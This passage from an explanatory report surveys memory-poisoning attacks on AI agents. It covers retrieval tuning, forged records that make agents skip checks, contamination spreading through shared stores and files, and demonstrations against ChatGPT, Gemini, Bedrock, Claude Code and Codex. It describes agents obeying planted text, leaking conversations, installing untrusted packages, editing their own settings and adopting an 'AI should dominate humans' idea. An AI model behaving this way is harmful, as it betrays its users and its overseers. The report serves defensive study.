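In a further test, the researchers followed the same attacks through all the stages. For related requests, the false memory changed the assistant's answers in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases and the agent's actions in 3.0% to 66.0%, depending on the model. Multiplying GPT-5.4's action rates from the separate tests gives nearly 80%, higher than any model's result in the full test. The standardised entries were probably easier to find and use than those a real attack leaves behind, so multiplying rates from separate tests can overstate the risk.

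### How similarity search selects entries

Many memory systems select entries by comparing vectors, as in RAG. If q is the vector for the user's request and m the vector for a stored entry, the usual score is the cosine similarity:

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, the search returns the top k entries even if none of them is very relevant to the request, so a planted entry only has to outrank enough of the others and doesn't have to be especially relevant itself.

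As with GhostWriter, the attacker can prepare for this search without seeing the store. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote down requests that a user might plausibly make on the subject, and then searched for the version of the false memory, m′, with the highest average score:

(1/n) × [sim(q₁, m′) + … + sim(qₙ, m′)]

A model proposed up to 100 rewordings of each memory, and another model rejected any that changed the meaning. The successful rewordings tended to use several near-synonyms and to sound like something a user would say. One embedding model, which turns text into vectors, scored the rewordings, and a different one handled the later searches, so an attacker probably doesn't need to know which embedding model the store uses.

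They then hid each false memory in a store of 40 to 60 entries. For related requests, the search returned the false memory at least 90% of the time, even with k = 5. For unrelated conversations, it returned the false memory 34% to 44% of the time with k = 15 and 3% to 6% with k = 5. But false memories about agents' actions came back at least 98% of the time at either setting, even when the task was unrelated. Planted rules about preparing or sending files resemble almost anything people ask an agent to do. A smaller k would therefore protect a chatbot better than an office agent. When a model chose the relevant entries, the rate for unrelated agent tasks fell to between 13% and 18%.

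Researchers began attacking the search step before agents commonly had their own memories. PoisonedRAG planted passages in a document collection so that the search would return them for chosen questions and the model would give the attacker's answer. AgentPoison (2024) planted worked examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base. The search returned these examples when a request contained a trigger, and the agent then copied them. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, decline to compare the success rates of such attacks with their own because the attacks differ in what the attacker can do and what counts as success. For instance, PoisonedRAG counts a wrong answer as a success, while AgentPoison changes what an agent does.

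AgentPoison's trigger lets the attacker control when the agent retrieves the poisoned entry, but someone has to include the trigger in the request. A false memory about the user needs no trigger, because the agent retrieves it in response to the user's ordinary questions.

Poisoned entries can also outrank genuine ones by outnumbering them. Torres and colleagues describe an earlier attack through an agent's tools that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. Removing duplicates from the store would stop this attack, but it might miss hundreds of different paraphrases.

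### What the agent can check the entry against

An agent that retrieves a false claim may not act on it, because it may have better information. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studied this with agents that look for weaknesses in software. These agents often search public write-ups by security researchers, and anyone can publish one. The false write-ups in the study contained no commands. One might, for example, describe a real weakness accurately and then give false reasons why it can't be exploited. An agent that believed this would give up on the correct approach.

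The tests covered 11 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises built around a deliberate weakness, and 11 real vulnerabilities. The models came from three families: Claude Opus 4 and 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. In some tests, Park and colleagues gave the model the false write-up directly. In others, they added it to a collection of 8,651 write-ups, and the agent had to find it through an ordinary search. They sort the results by what could have refuted the false claim:

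| Where the refuting evidence was | What the models did |
|---|---|
| In the code or files the agent had been given | Rejected the claim |
| In the model's general knowledge | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones accepted |
| In the behaviour of outside software that the agent would have had to test | Accepted the claim |

Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three well-known real vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, and accepted false claims about seven that became public after its training data ended. The remaining real vulnerability was a weakness in the Redis database. An earlier model had accepted the false claim about it, but Opus 4.6 had enough background information about Redis to reject it.

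The pattern is plausible but less tidy than the table suggests. Park and colleagues assigned the real vulnerabilities to categories partly from the results, so the match between the two doesn't confirm a prediction. In some tests, they also removed the correct write-ups from the collection, leaving only the false one. This is fair for a newly public vulnerability, which may have only one write-up, but less so for an old one.

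The tests that changed only the available evidence are more convincing. In one challenge, Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini all accepted a false claim when they had no other evidence to check it against. An agent working through the full system found the same write-up, saw that the code contradicted it, and rejected it. Telling the model to separate verifiable claims from unverifiable ones cut acceptance from 100% to zero or nearly zero in five challenges. Retrieving several sources also helped when one of them was correct. None of the agents checked the exact version of the outside software or tried it out.

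People, not an agent, wrote the write-ups in this collection, so the study covers only retrieval and action. An LLM wiki could have the same problem if it contains a claim about something its sources don't describe.

Karamchandani and colleagues forged evidence that an agent had already made a required check, by planting records that look like the agent's own notes on past work. For example, a hospital assistant is supposed to validate patient data before importing it. The forged notes state that an earlier step already validated data from this source, and further notes cite a growing number of previous runs as precedent. The agent skips validation because its memory contains records that it was already done.

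On the hospital task, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 52% of trials on question answering and 48% on a shopping task. A trial counted as a success only if the same agent had behaved safely with an empty memory. The researchers attribute the difference between tasks to what else the agent could see. The hospital assistant had only the notes to guide its choice between importing and validating, whereas the other two agents also had search results or product listings.

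These rates assume that the attacker can write directly to the memory and label the notes as the agent's own verified work, so w is effectively 1. The memory also seems to have held little besides the forged notes, and the models are old. Still, it is normal for such an agent to rely on old notes. On ordinary tasks, the hospital assistant retrieved its past reasoning 98% of the time and used it in 63.3% of cases.

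A student project at Stanford found much less harm after retrieval. The students trained a small model to write false entries for a finance assistant's memory, such as a wrong figure for the user's rent. In 600 trials, the search returned the false entry among its top five results 96.5% of the time, but the assistant gave the false value in only 8.8%. It repeated the false value in 24% of trials about the user's pay and in none about a subscription price or a budget target.

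In about half of the trials, the assistant also had part of the user's transaction records. It gave the false value in 6.8% of those trials and 10.7% of the rest. The records can't explain most of its resistance to the false entry, since the rate was low without them too. The main reason was probably that the true entry usually remained in the memory alongside the false one. In a separate test, the false value appeared in five of 18 answers when the assistant could choose whether to look things up, and in one of 18 when it had to look them up. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

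The finance assistant was a single invented system running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Neither its 8.8% nor the hospital assistant's 100% is a forecast for current products. In both cases, the agent's behaviour followed the evidence it had. The finance assistant could usually see the true figure, while the hospital assistant had only the forged notes.

### Genuine entries on the same subject

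If true entries protect an agent, a memory that has been in use for a while should be harder to poison than an empty one. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) tests this on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attack is a version of MINJA, in which Dong and colleagues poisoned a shared memory by asking the agent questions. In this version, the attacker tries to make the agent return another patient's data.

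The researchers tried 50 phrasings of the attack, first on an empty memory. They then added six ordinary entries, two of them about the same patient, and varied how many entries the search returned. The last two columns of the table show how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

| Ordinary entries in memory | Entries returned | Injection rate, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
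|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 3 | 100% | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 100% | 38% | 27% |

The paper's "injection rate" depends on both writing and retrieval. For GPT-4o-mini, it rises with the number of entries the search returns, which wouldn't happen if it measured writing alone. In the last row, the GPT-4o-mini test had six ordinary entries and four planted ones, so a search that returned ten entries returned the whole memory. The attack still worked only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory held no ordinary entries. The ordinary entries therefore kept some planted entries out of the results and also gave the model correct examples to follow.

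The researchers expect the attack to do even worse in a real hospital, where the memory could hold millions of records. That may be right for hospitals, but the evidence is limited. The experiment used a single pair of patients, and its search ranked entries by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. The planted questions contained a second patient's number, which put them further from the later question. A vector search might not lower their rank in the same way, and an attacker could reword them to rank higher.

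The size of the memory may matter less than how many entries cover the same subject as the false one. Pulipaka and colleagues had more ordinary entries than the hospital study, but their search still found the false entry for nearly every related request, presumably because few of the others were on the same subject. A hospital agent answers many near-identical questions, so its memory contains many genuine entries that could be retrieved instead of a false one. A personal assistant might have no true entry on, say, how its user likes contracts worded, so a search on that subject would find only the false one.

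The hospital researchers also built two defences. One checks each question and answer for suspicious phrases and unsafe code. The other gives every candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1, admits only high scorers to the memory, and lowers the scores of older entries over time. With GPT-4o-mini doing the checking, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them poisoned, and gave all 82 a perfect score.

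That result is worse than it may sound, because the scoring could use the dataset's correct answers, which a real hospital wouldn't have. Filtering at retrieval doesn't stop a poisoned entry that has a perfect score. The ordinary entries weakened the attack more than the trust scores did, although the researchers didn't test the two together.

### The invoice from Tarn Fixings

In the invented example, the fraudster sends the invoice with the new account number themselves, so they don't have to wait for the right conversation. The invoice leads the assistant to open the Tarn Fixings page. The page doesn't have to outrank other pages, so r is close to 1, and the ten-conversation formula matters less than what the assistant does with the page.

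Whether a poisoned entry changes what a later agent does depends on what else the agent reads. The manufacturer's procedure for checking bank details is easy to verify because the company has a written rule. But the assistant opens only the index and the supplier's page, and nothing there contradicts the email procedure. If the developer had it open the payment rules before every payment, it would see the true procedure as well as the false one, just as the Stanford tests included both a true rent and a false one.

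The fraudster could get around even that with a different lie, such as a statement on the page that a colleague had phoned Tarn Fixings in April and confirmed the new account. The assistant could then read the company's rule, agree with it, and pay, because its own notes would show that somebody had already made the call.

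## How far does poison spread when a store is shared?

So far, one assistant has both written and read the Tarn Fixings page. A real manufacturer's buyers, accounts staff and other agents might all use the same wiki, and its bookkeeping firm might have a copy. A bad entry can then travel in three ways:

- **From one user to another.** Several people share an agent, and what it stores while working for one of them affects its work for the rest.
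- **From one agent to another.** An agent reads notes or files that a different agent wrote.
- **From one organisation to another.** A company's agent reads a bundle or documentation that outsiders published.

### Colleagues who share an agent

Companies can already buy agents with a shared memory. *MemPoison* gives the example of Claude Tag, Anthropic's team agent for Slack, which serves everyone in a channel and builds up lasting context about it. A dishonest member could try an attack like MINJA there. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *No Attacker Needed* that honest users can also cause errors.

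In the paper's main example, a user asks a hospital agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and stores the exchange. Another user then asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number because the agent applies the first user's definition.

The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent could do correctly without it, and ran every pair three times. The agents ran on GPT-4o and worked with two sets of hospital records and a simulated Slack workspace. They also tried a cleaning step, in which a model removes personal definitions, preferences and working habits from each exchange before the system saves it. The table shows how often the stored convention changed the later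 user's result.

| Shared store | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack conversations | 57% | 6% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well on Slack because the store held only conversation. The hospital agent's store also held the code used to answer each question. The cleaner could delete a rounding rule from the text, but the agent reused the code, which still rounded. Conventions about the whole procedure were the hardest to remove. On MIMIC-III, cleaning lowered their rate only from 44% to 41%.

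GPT-4o is an old model, and Yang and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to clash, so ordinary coworkers sharing a store would encounter fewer errors than this. They might not notice these errors, though. On eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer.

### Trust laundering

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler describes trust laundering as mixing untrusted data with trusted data so that the result passes for normal context. One of his examples of how poisoned memory spreads is MemoryTrap, his team's since-fixed attack on Claude Code's memory. A summary is enough to launder trust between agents, because when one agent summarises outside text, the next sees only that a trusted agent wrote the summary. Habler argues that agents that share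 memories pass on trust along with the data.

Suppose the manufacturer also has a finance assistant, which writes a monthly note for the bookkeeping firm, and that the firm's own agent makes the payments. The supplier's claim then goes through two summaries:

| Text | Apparent author | What a reader finds by checking the source |
|---|---|---|
| The PDF: the manufacturer confirms new bank details by email | The supplier | This is the original |
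| The wiki page: "Payments: confirm new bank details by email" | The purchasing assistant | A list of documents, including the PDF |
| The monthly note: "For Tarn Fixings, confirm new bank details by email" | The client's finance assistant | The wiki page |

The finance assistant copied the wiki accurately and cited it. If the firm's agent follows the citation, it finds the same sentence on the wiki page and may well conclude that the claim is sound. To discover that a supplier made the claim, it would have to check the wiki page's own source, but the firm probably can't open the manufacturer's source folder. An agent that reads both the note and the wiki page might count them as two sources.

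*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) treats laundering as the central problem of memory security. Its test attack got past defences that track an entry's ancestry and defences that give each entry a trust score.

Some false claims may be corrected as they spread. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models and contaminated all of them, at rates from 20% to 100%. False facts that conflicted with a model's training were corrected, but planted preferences persisted. No model learns in training how this manufacturer checks bank details, so the email procedure would probably persist too.

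### Text that copies itself

The email procedure spreads only if an agent happens to repeat it, but an attacker can also write text that leads each agent to pass it on. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated this in *Here Comes The AI Worm* with Morris-II, an attack on email assistants that use RAG. The assistants stored incoming mail and retrieved it when they wrote new messages, so a hostile email could make them copy it into outgoing mail, and from there it could enter other people's stores. The attack also extracted confidential data.

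Morris-II depended on software that stored every message. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents would adopt and spread an idea through ordinary messages. Six programming agents worked on a shared project, and each kept a notes file. One agent started with instructions to promote an idea and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its notes clearly promoted the idea.

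Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, the idea rarely spread any further. A short warning in the system prompt made the agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

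*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), published a month later, gives more cause for concern. The assistants it studies belong to different people, have private memories and never communicate directly, but they read and write files that their users exchange. For the attack to spread, the hostile text has to persist in one assistant's memory, get into a file that the assistant later writes for another purpose, and infect the next assistant that reads the file. Paraphrasing degrades the text at each step, so in the main tests the attacker also ran an outside service that restored it.

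The researchers built 36 simulated workflows with 3 to 12 people each, in settings such as customer support, healthcare and home life. Each run began with one poisoned file. In the table, the first assistant in a chain is infected by that file, and each later one is infected by a file that an infected assistant wrote.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs with a chain of two or more | Runs with a chain of four or more |
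|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

If S(h) is the chance that a chain reaches at least h assistants, and p the chance that it continues from one assistant to the next, then

S(h) = S(1) × pʰ⁻¹

The researchers estimate p at 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so half of the surviving chains die out every two steps. For Kimi K2.6, p is 0.84 and half die out every four steps. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, p is 0.98, and most chains stopped only because the simulation ended.

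In larger simulations with 30 assistants, the attack reached 60% to 80% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to the paper's conclusion, a single file reached 60% to 100% of agents, but these larger runs started with three poisoned files.

Several features of the tests favoured the attacker. Every assistant in a run used the same model, and the researchers tuned the text to that model, so an office that used several models might stop the spread sooner. The assistants ran in OpenClaw, which doesn't screen what they save and lets them contact public websites by default. Finding the attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development jobs. For Grok 4.6, the researchers stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, chains were reaching a second assistant only about a fifth of the time. The researchers reasonably warn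 that this doesn't make Grok immune, because Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage.

### Documentation that other companies' agents read

Programming agents often need current instructions for other companies' software. Context Hub, an open-source service that the AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced, supplies them from a public collection. Contributors propose documents on GitHub, and the maintainers decide which to accept. In *crowdsourced context for coding agents*, Ng describes a plan for agents to share what they discover about tools and errors in the documentation. Agents run by many strangers would then write to the same knowledge store.

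Mickey Shmueli tested Context Hub in March 2026 and published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. He wrote two false guides, one for the payment company Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. In each guide, he told the agent to use a software package that didn't exist and to make using it a rule in the project's CLAUDE.md. He then ran Claude Code 240 times, 80 with each of three Claude models.

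| Model | Added the false package to the project | Added it to CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

In some runs, Sonnet warned the user that the package looked suspicious but added it anyway. The changes to CLAUDE.md matter most for spread because developers usually share that file with everyone else on the project, whose agents then load the false rule too.

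The agents had instructions to always consult Context Hub and follow its setup steps, which probably raised these rates. Shmueli also develops LAP, a rival to Context Hub. He served the guides from his own computer without submitting them to the public collection, so the test doesn't show whether the maintainers would have accepted them. The maintainers never approved the guides, though SC Media, relaying a report in The Register, describes their approval as the step that completes the attack.

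Shmueli's evidence about the review process is indirect. Maintainers accepted some documentation changes within hours, and some core team members approved their own, while three proposed security fixes received no review. Someone else had filed a detailed vulnerability report on 12 March, which was assigned to a core team member, but the maintainers had not publicly acknowledged it by the time Shmueli wrote. He found no published way to report a security problem privately, and he didn't send the maintainers his own findings as a proposed change.

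Context7, a similar service, had a related flaw called ContextCrush. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 passed contributors' custom rules to agents exactly as submitted. Its operator, Upstash, published a fix in February 2026.

*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes better evidence that such text crosses from one organisation to another. Researchers collected 8,265 of the `llms.txt` and `llms-full.txt` files that websites publish for language models. On 120 sites, these files pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that reported back when a computer ran them. Within an hour, they received a report from a computer at a Fortune 500 company,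 and a few dozen more followed. Claude, Codex and Hermes were among the agents involved. The researchers hadn't altered anyone's documentation.

A recipient of an OKF bundle is exposed in much the same way, because the format doesn't protect the reasoning or actions of an agent that adopts the contents (*PerMIT*, 2026).

### What slows the spread

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of others each case infects. The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant infected early on infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others. If a safeguard blocks a share b of transmissions at random, R falls to R × (1 − b). Blocking about a quarter of transmissions would therefore bring an R of 1.3 below 1, and blocking just over half would do the same for an R of 2.1. So an imperfect safeguard can contain an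 outbreak, as long as the attacker can't adapt to it.

Giving each user a separate store closes the route by which one hospital user's definition reached another. It doesn't stop poison that travels in files, which infected assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* even though their memories were already private. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar result, in which some agents passed goals to later agents through shared files after researchers had disabled their memory. Clearing an infected assistant's memory may not help for long either, because the file can infect it again. In one run of the larger simulations, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections.

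Agents that read less of a shared store are less likely to be infected. When an uninfected assistant read an infected file, it adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the files it read were infected. Narrow retrieval should lower that share further, unless the poisoned entry ranks near the top.

More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run. An owner can usually find out which pages have the most readers, so it makes sense to check those first.

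Readers that check sources can stop a false claim before they repeat it, but only if the check can reveal that the claim is false. An agent could catch Shmueli's false package by looking it up and finding no such package. That check would fail once an attacker had registered the name, as the researchers who studied the `llms.txt` files did. The bookkeeping firm's agent has the same problem with the email procedure, because the page it can open agrees with the note. The firm would do better to phone the manufacturer on a number it already has and ask how the manufacturer checks new bank details.

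## What has been found in products in use?

Most of the attacks described so far ran in benchmarks and simulated offices. Researchers have also attacked the memories of products that people use every day, and a few companies and criminals have tried similar methods on real users.

These cases provide three grades of evidence. In a demonstration, a researcher gets an attack to work, usually on their own account or on a system they built. A fixed flaw is a weakness that a researcher reported and the vendor removed. Real use means someone tried the attack on people who didn't know about it. A fix shows that the vendor took the weakness seriously, but neither a fix nor a demonstration shows that the attack harmed anyone.

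### ChatGPT, 2024

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that text from outside sources could write to ChatGPT's memory. His post *ChatGPT*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes: a Google document that the user mentions in a chat, an uploaded image, and a web page. ChatGPT saved each bullet point of the hostile text in the document as a memory and recalled it in new conversations. Hostile text could also make ChatGPT delete all of the user's stored memories.

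The web page failed at first because ChatGPT read it but wouldn't call the tool that saves memories. Rehberger then had the page ask for a picture as well as a memory, which worked at least two or three times. He concluded that OpenAI had no firm rule against saving memories after ChatGPT had read outside text, and probably relied on a model to spot the attack. OpenAI closed his report about the false memories as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security flaw.

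In June, Rehberger reported a more serious attack, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A hostile page made ChatGPT save an instruction to load an image from the attacker's server and include the conversation in the image's web address. The server received the text when the app requested the image, which could be invisible to the user. Because ChatGPT used its memories in every new conversation, the Mac app kept sending the attacker the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

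Rehberger had reported the image trick in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory. OpenAI added a check on image addresses that December, but only to the web version, and the Mac app came out in 2024 with the old weakness. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024. The fix stopped the leak but did not fully address the planting of false memories, which had also been demonstrated. Rehberger points out that a website could still write memories. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a later demonstration, a shared file made ChatGPT save an instruction to leak data before answering any question.

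### Gemini, 2025

Google's Gemini generally refused to use sensitive tools, including its memory, while it was processing an outsider's document. Rehberger got around this with delayed tool invocation, a technique he had described in an earlier post, Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. The document doesn't ask for the tool straight away but sets a condition that the user will probably meet later. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the attack goes as follows:

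1. The user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary.
2. Hidden text makes Gemini add a line to its summary, to the effect that it should save certain facts if the user answers "yes", "sure" or "no". The summary ends by offering to tell the user more.
3. The user answers, and Gemini takes the answer as a request from the user to save the facts.

Rehberger used this method to get Gemini to save to memory that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. The user can notice the attack from the added line in the summary or from the notice Gemini displays when it saves a memory. But few people closely read a long summary that they requested to save time.

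Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low but left open whether the product team would fix it. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, disagrees with the rating because people say "yes" or "no" in nearly every conversation. He seems right about the likelihood, and Dash and colleagues later found that two other agents usually stored text planted with this trick. Techzine reports that Google had limited some of Rehberger's earlier attacks by restricting the links that Gemini could display. That restriction makes it harder to get data out but doesn't stop false entries.

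OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Its summary describes researchers demonstrating a method, although the headline might suggest an attack outside research.

### A travel assistant on Amazon's platform, October 2025

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, attacked the step in which an agent summarises a finished session. The team built its own travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers. At the end of each session, the service has a model write a summary. It can keep this summary for up to 365 days and adds it to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

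In Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, an attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a page about national parks. Hidden text on the page includes forged tags, which make the summarising model treat part of the page as instructions for writing the summary. The assistant answers the user's question normally because the hidden text targets the summary rather than the conversation.

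Amazon's default prompt for the summary made this easier. It instructs the model to include at least two topics, the user's goals and the assistant's actions, and never to forget any detail. The model filed the attacker's instructions under an extra topic, a made-up "validation goal". When the user came back several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker. It put them into a web address and requested that address with its ordinary tool for reading web pages.

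Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent such attacks by turning on Bedrock's protections, in particular a filter for prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left this filter off, so its demonstration doesn't test Amazon's claim, and developers who turn the filter on may be much safer. Unit 42 says the attack is not a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Bedrock is a real product, but only Unit 42's team used the assistant.

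### Companies that plant recommendations, February 2026

The clearest evidence of real use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting hidden requests behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

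Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a code package for adding these buttons to a website. Such tools are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

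This attack differs from those on ChatGPT and Gemini because the hostile text arrives as the user's own message. Safeguards against instructions in documents may therefore not apply to it. The user can see the prompt by hovering over the button, but most people probably don't check a link's full address before clicking.

In Microsoft's illustration, a made-up website appears among the assistant's saved memories after one click. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is also invented. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the real buttons, how many memories changed or whether anyone received worse advice, so the 50 prompts are evidence of attempts, and their success rate is unknown. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot, its own assistant, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

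All the companies were real businesses, so this is closer to spam than to theft. It could still cause more serious harm, because many of the sites have comment sections or forums. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers post there.

### MemoryTrap, 2026

Idan Habler's team at Cisco developed MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code. The flaw it exploited has been fixed, and the team had recently disclosed it when Habler spoke to Help Net Security in April 2026.

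The attack starts when a developer asks Claude Code to set up a software project that they have copied from the internet. Claude Code notices that the project needs some packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and offers to install them. The developer agrees. npm lets a package run a script during installation, and according to Cisco, the attacker's script makes three changes:

- It overwrites the notes that Claude Code keeps for every project on the computer.
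- It changes the global settings so that a command runs before each of the user's prompts and adds its output to the context window.
- It turns automatic memory back on whenever the user starts Claude Code, in case they had switched it off.

Cisco first planted a note with a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code complied every time. The team then planted notes that presented bad security practice as a project requirement. When they asked where to keep a secret access key, Claude Code recommended, without warning, putting it directly in the source code, where anyone with access to the project could read it.

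Claude Code treated the notes as authoritative partly because it loaded the top of each notes file into its system prompt. Anthropic removed users' memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post by one of the people involved in the Cisco research, calls this the right fix for the path the researchers found. The change gives the notes less authority, but a script can still rewrite them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, including any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

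That position is partly reasonable, because someone who can run code on a developer's computer can already do a lot of damage. But the memory also lets an attacker keep influencing the developer's work after the project is gone, through advice that seems to come from the developer's own assistant. Cisco didn't report that anyone had used the attack against real developers.

### A simulated travel assistant, August 2026

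Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a scenario that brought the security company Forcepoint a good deal of press attention. An assistant reads a web page about flight disruption, where hidden text names a fake company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and stores this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

This demonstration is weaker than the others because it didn't involve a product or even a language model. The published code is a short Python program that saves any text matching a few set phrases, and the example page contains those phrases, so the attack was almost certain to work. Faizan calls it a concept and not a full attack scenario. The code mainly illustrates a way of scoring memories for risk.

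TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that researchers have already demonstrated such attacks against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. This claim is broadly true of the technique, but Forcepoint's program provides no evidence about those products.

### A hostile file on a customer's computer, October 2026

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a case, reported by the security company Forever Security, that probably involved a criminal. The company's software found a hostile file called AGENTS.md on a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a package that belonged to a known criminal campaign. The software blocked the installation. Nobody knew how the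 file got there, though a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's permission.

When Forever's researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it followed the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in for the package. Codex also changed its own settings, so every later session on the computer, in any project, ran the attacker's command. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. About half of Forever's customers run a programming agent in that folder.

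The researchers also wrote their own file for Claude Code, with instructions to make a small settings change that would send the user's requests, including their login token, to an attacker's server. Claude Code made the change about half the time.

The file on the customer's computer shows that someone outside research was writing text for agents to load and obey. It is not memory poisoning in the strict sense, because the attacker wrote it and no model turned outside text into an entry. The account comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and it describes one customer. Forever says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch here, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended.

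### How common are real attacks?

David Kasabji said in IT Pro on 3 November 2026 that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning broadly. That fits these cases if "attackers" means criminals, since none includes a confirmed theft or fraud that began with a poisoned memory. But the technique had already spread beyond researchers to marketers. Kasabji expects attackers to adopt it as a quiet way to keep influence over a system, since no hostile program has to keep running.

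Newer figures suggest wider use of hostile text, though not of poisoned memories in particular. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Of the agent skills Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or similar manipulation, 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out, and none ran hostile code during installation. A hostile skill can have the same effect as a poisoned entry. The percentages cover only the flagged skills and don't show how many people installed one.

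The public record probably misses many cases, partly because the harm comes late. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes an experiment in which researchers ran eight small virtual worlds, with ten agents each, for 16 days. In one case, agents stored a hostile web address and opened it again about 46 hours later. Anyone who checked just after the attack could have thought it was over, and memories in real systems can last for months.

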